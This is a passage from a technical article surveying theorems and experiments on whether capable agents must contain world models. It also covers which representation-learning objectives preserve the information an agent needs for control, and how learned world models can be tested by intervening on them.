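Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal model, which in the formal result means that the agent's policy contains the same information as the model. An observer could estimate p quite accurately from a lookup table of the doctor's best decisions for a thousand values of q, even though no entry in the table is a probability or a causal arrow. The observer would do the causal reasoning, using a utility function that the table does not contain.

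A real agent cannot store a separate decision for every possible mixture, so it has to generalise. A compact causal model would be one efficient way to do so, but the theorem does not show that it is the only way, or that researchers could find such a model in a particular part of a network.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem in which the environment's dynamics stay the same and the agent's goals vary. The theorem also covers actions that change the environment's state. The environment has finitely many states, the agent observes the current state completely, and every state is reachable from every other. The world model is the transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

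A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching a room and then pressing a button, or a choice between several sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An observer can then estimate every transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

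√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. Suppose a robot is learning to open a stiff door, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. The observer offers the robot two ways to succeed. It can go left first and then have at most k of its next 50 pushes open the door, or go right first and then have more than k open it. An optimal robot goes right if k is 14 or less and left if k is 15 or more, so the observer can estimate the probability as 15/50 = 0.3. The robot must choose a direction before it has pushed the door, so it cannot learn the probability by trial and error during the task.

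The bound is weak for rare events. With a depth of 101 and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.07 for a transition with a probability of 0.5. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the maximum error is 0.014, which exceeds the probability itself. An agent could therefore be highly competent by this definition and still assign zero probability to a failure that happens one time in a hundred.

The theorem also fails for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even optimal choices by such an agent place no useful limits on the transition probabilities. The choices show only which action is more likely to succeed, so an agent would choose the same action whether the chances were 90% and 80% or 20% and 10%.

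In experiments by Richens and colleagues, the recovered world model became more accurate as agents learned to achieve deeper goals, with errors falling roughly as 1/√n, where n is the goal depth. They report that recovery worked even when agents strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

#### Weakening the assumptions

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, points out that the original assumptions weaken the result, because real environments are often only partly observable and many agents choose their actions partly at random. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that randomise in a fully observable environment, the new version requires δ to be below one half and gives a less accurate estimate.

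Cifuentes also requires a less general agent. The goal about the door covers every possible order of successes and failures in 50 pushes, which is about a quadrillion sequences. Cifuentes proves that an observer can recover the world model from goals that offer a choice between only two sequences.

Neither version implies that the agent will perform well under a shift, because the transition function describes the effects of the agent's own actions in an environment whose rules stay fixed. A robot may know exactly how often its pushes open a door without knowing what would happen if someone oiled the hinges. The 2024 theorem covers such changes but requires the agent to be competent under them. The 2025 theorem requires competence at many goals in one unchanging environment.

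### What a representation must keep for control

Both theorems are about whole policies. To choose an encoder for an agent, one needs to know whether an agent that receives only the representation can still act optimally. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, gave a definition for agents that receive a reward at each step. Let Q*(s, a) be the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. A representation φ is sufficient for a given reward function if

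φ(s) = φ(s′) implies Q*(s, a) = Q*(s′, a) for every action a

A weaker definition, requiring only that merged states have the same best action, would not always let an agent learn the optimal policy. Suppose driving straight on is best on two roads, but one leads to a large reward and the other to a small one. An encoder that merged the roads would satisfy the weaker definition, but an agent learning from its output could not find out which road to choose. With the stronger definition, a standard learning algorithm is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy eventually.

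Engineers often train the encoder before they know the task, by maximising some mutual information between states and actions in recorded data. Rakelly and colleagues compared three such objectives:

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Sufficient for every reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ) | Yes |
| State-only information | I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ) | No |
| Inverse information | I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ given Zₜ) | No |

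Here Zₜ is the representation at time t, Aₜ is the action, and k is a number of steps.

#### Leaving out the action

In *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control?*, a plain-language account of the work, Rakelly (2022) uses a car driving to a city to illustrate the failure of state-only information. The car can turn left and then right, or right and then left. An adapted version has four places: home, the city and two junctions. From home or the city, a left turn leads to junction A and a right turn leads to junction B. At A, a right turn leads to the city and a left turn leads home. At B, a left turn leads to the city and a right turn leads home.

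Suppose the recorded driver turned left and right at random. From either junction, the car then reached the city half of the time and home the other half. Knowing which junction the car was at therefore does not help to predict where it went next, unless one also knows which way it turned. With k = 1 and all four places equally common, the objectives have these values:

| The encoder | State-only | Forward | Inverse |
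|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four places apart | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Merges the two junctions | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Merging the junctions does not lower the state-only objective, but it leaves the agent unable to tell which turn is correct. In Rakelly and colleagues' version of the problem, a policy based on the merged representation earned half the best possible reward.

#### Keeping only what the agent can influence

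Inverse information measures how well one can tell from two successive representations which action the agent took. It avoids the mistake with the junctions but can discard the colour of a traffic light. Whether a car has moved reveals whether the driver chose to go or stop, and the colour of the light adds nothing. An encoder can therefore represent red and green lights identically and still maximise the objective, but a driver who receives only this representation does not know when to stop.

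Requiring the encoder to predict the current reward as well does not fix the problem. A car waiting at a red light and one waiting at a green light may have received the same reward so far, and their rewards differ only after the next action. To act well, an agent needs to know about conditions that it cannot change but that determine what its actions will achieve.

A representation that maximises forward information keeps both the junction and the light, because it preserves everything in the current state that helps to predict the next one. It also keeps every predictable object beside the road, even those that don't matter for driving. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that any representation sufficient for every task must contain at least as much information as the smallest one that maximises forward information.

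#### The falling fruit

To test whether these losses happen in practice, Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on images from 50,000 steps of random play in a video game where the player moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. They then froze each encoder and trained an agent on its output.

The player cannot influence the fruit, and the encoder trained on inverse information recorded its position poorly. Agents using this encoder learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. In a second version of the game, the paddle had a gripper that needed to be open to catch the fruit. A decoder predicted the gripper's state from the state-only representation no better than chance, so the agent could do little more than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The encoder trained on forward information worked in both games.

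The differences grew when the researchers replaced the background with randomly placed coloured circles. An agent that learned directly from these images performed poorly, which suggests that a good representation helps even though the raw image contains all the information.

Rakelly explains that the team also used an information bottleneck to select the most compressed representation among those that maximised each objective. The bottleneck makes the experiments a good test of what each objective allows an encoder to discard. Without it, an encoder might have kept the fruit anyway, since none of the objectives penalises extra information.

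### Forecasting under one policy

State-only information fails because it ignores the actions in the data. Even a representation that predicts the future perfectly may be sufficient only while everyone keeps acting as before. Aryan (2026), in *AID*, distinguishes these cases for the servers that run AI models. A representation has forecast sufficiency if it preserves the information needed to predict future quantities under the policy that produced the logs. For controlled-state sufficiency, it must do so under every policy in a stated class:

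P(future | history, π) = P(future | Z, π) for every policy π in the class

The policies in this comparison may use only the information in Z. Otherwise, a policy could respond to details that Z omits, and Z would not be enough to predict even the policy's actions.

For example, suppose two servers store partial results to answer returning customers faster. A router always sends each customer's requests to the server that holds their data, so every request gets a fast answer. Someone forecasting response times does not need to know which server holds whose data, so even a constant representation has forecast sufficiency. If the operator starts alternating requests between the servers, the representation must include which server holds each customer's data.

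Aryan's third property, intervention identification, means that the system's response to an intervention is identifiable. The router's logs contain no requests sent to the wrong server, so they provide no data on how slow those requests would be, however much detail the representation keeps. Rakelly and colleagues avoided this problem by recording actions chosen at random, which covered every option and did not depend on any hidden variable.

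Aryan also derives a limit on predictions from incomplete records. Suppose the logs show only how full a server's store is. Two servers may have equally full stores, but only one contains the data for the next request, so that server answers quickly and the other slowly. Any prediction based only on fullness must give the same probability of a fast answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. In general, if two possible systems produce the same records but respond differently to an action, any prediction based on those records is wrong by at least half the difference between their responses for at least one of the systems.

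These results are elementary, as Aryan acknowledges, and the paper includes no tests on real servers. Its main use is to make a claim of sufficiency more precise by requiring a list of the actions the claim covers.

### Testing learned world models

Researchers increasingly use the term "world model" for models that predict video, text or robot movements. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term covers anything from models of how actions change a state to video generators and learned simulators. Some of these may forecast well without predicting the effects of new actions, so testing their accuracy on ordinary recordings is not enough.

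One way to test such a model is to intervene on its internal representation. Richens and Everitt discuss a 2022 study in which Li and colleagues trained a language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's activations contained a representation of the board. When the researchers changed this representation, the predicted moves changed to match the new board, even for positions unlike those in the training data. This showed that the network's predictions depended on the representation.

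Othello is an easy case, however, because the sequence of moves completely determines the board, leaving no hidden confounder, and the rules never change. Richens and colleagues also distinguish a representation of the current state from a world model, which in their sense predicts how actions change the state.

Another approach is to intervene on the real or simulated system and compare its response with the model's prediction. Sandilya, Liston and Grosenick (2026), in *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, did this with diffusion models, which generate images or video by gradually removing noise. They froze a pretrained diffusion model and trained a small network to turn the model's internal representation into a few coordinates. The training used information about time or the controls applied to the system, which helps separate variables that the original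 representation mixes.

Sandilya and colleagues prove a theorem in which each learned coordinate corresponds to one true variable of the system, though possibly in a different order and on a different scale. The theorem requires that the diffusion representation already preserve the entire state and that the times or controls vary enough to separate the variables. They warn that training on an arbitrary contrastive objective, which pulls similar examples together and pushes others apart, does not guarantee this result.

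In a simulation of falling bodies, the method recovered the causal graph exactly. Sandilya and colleagues also trained a model of a simulated two-legged robot's dynamics in the new coordinates and tested it on changes to the controls that were absent from the training data. The model predicted the direction of the robot's responses and how they developed over time.

This is better evidence of a useful world model than accurate video prediction, because the test included new interventions. The main result concerns the direction and timing of the responses, but a controller would usually need their size too. The test also changed only the robot's controls, so it does not show whether the predictions would hold if the mechanics changed, such as with a heavier leg or a slippery floor.
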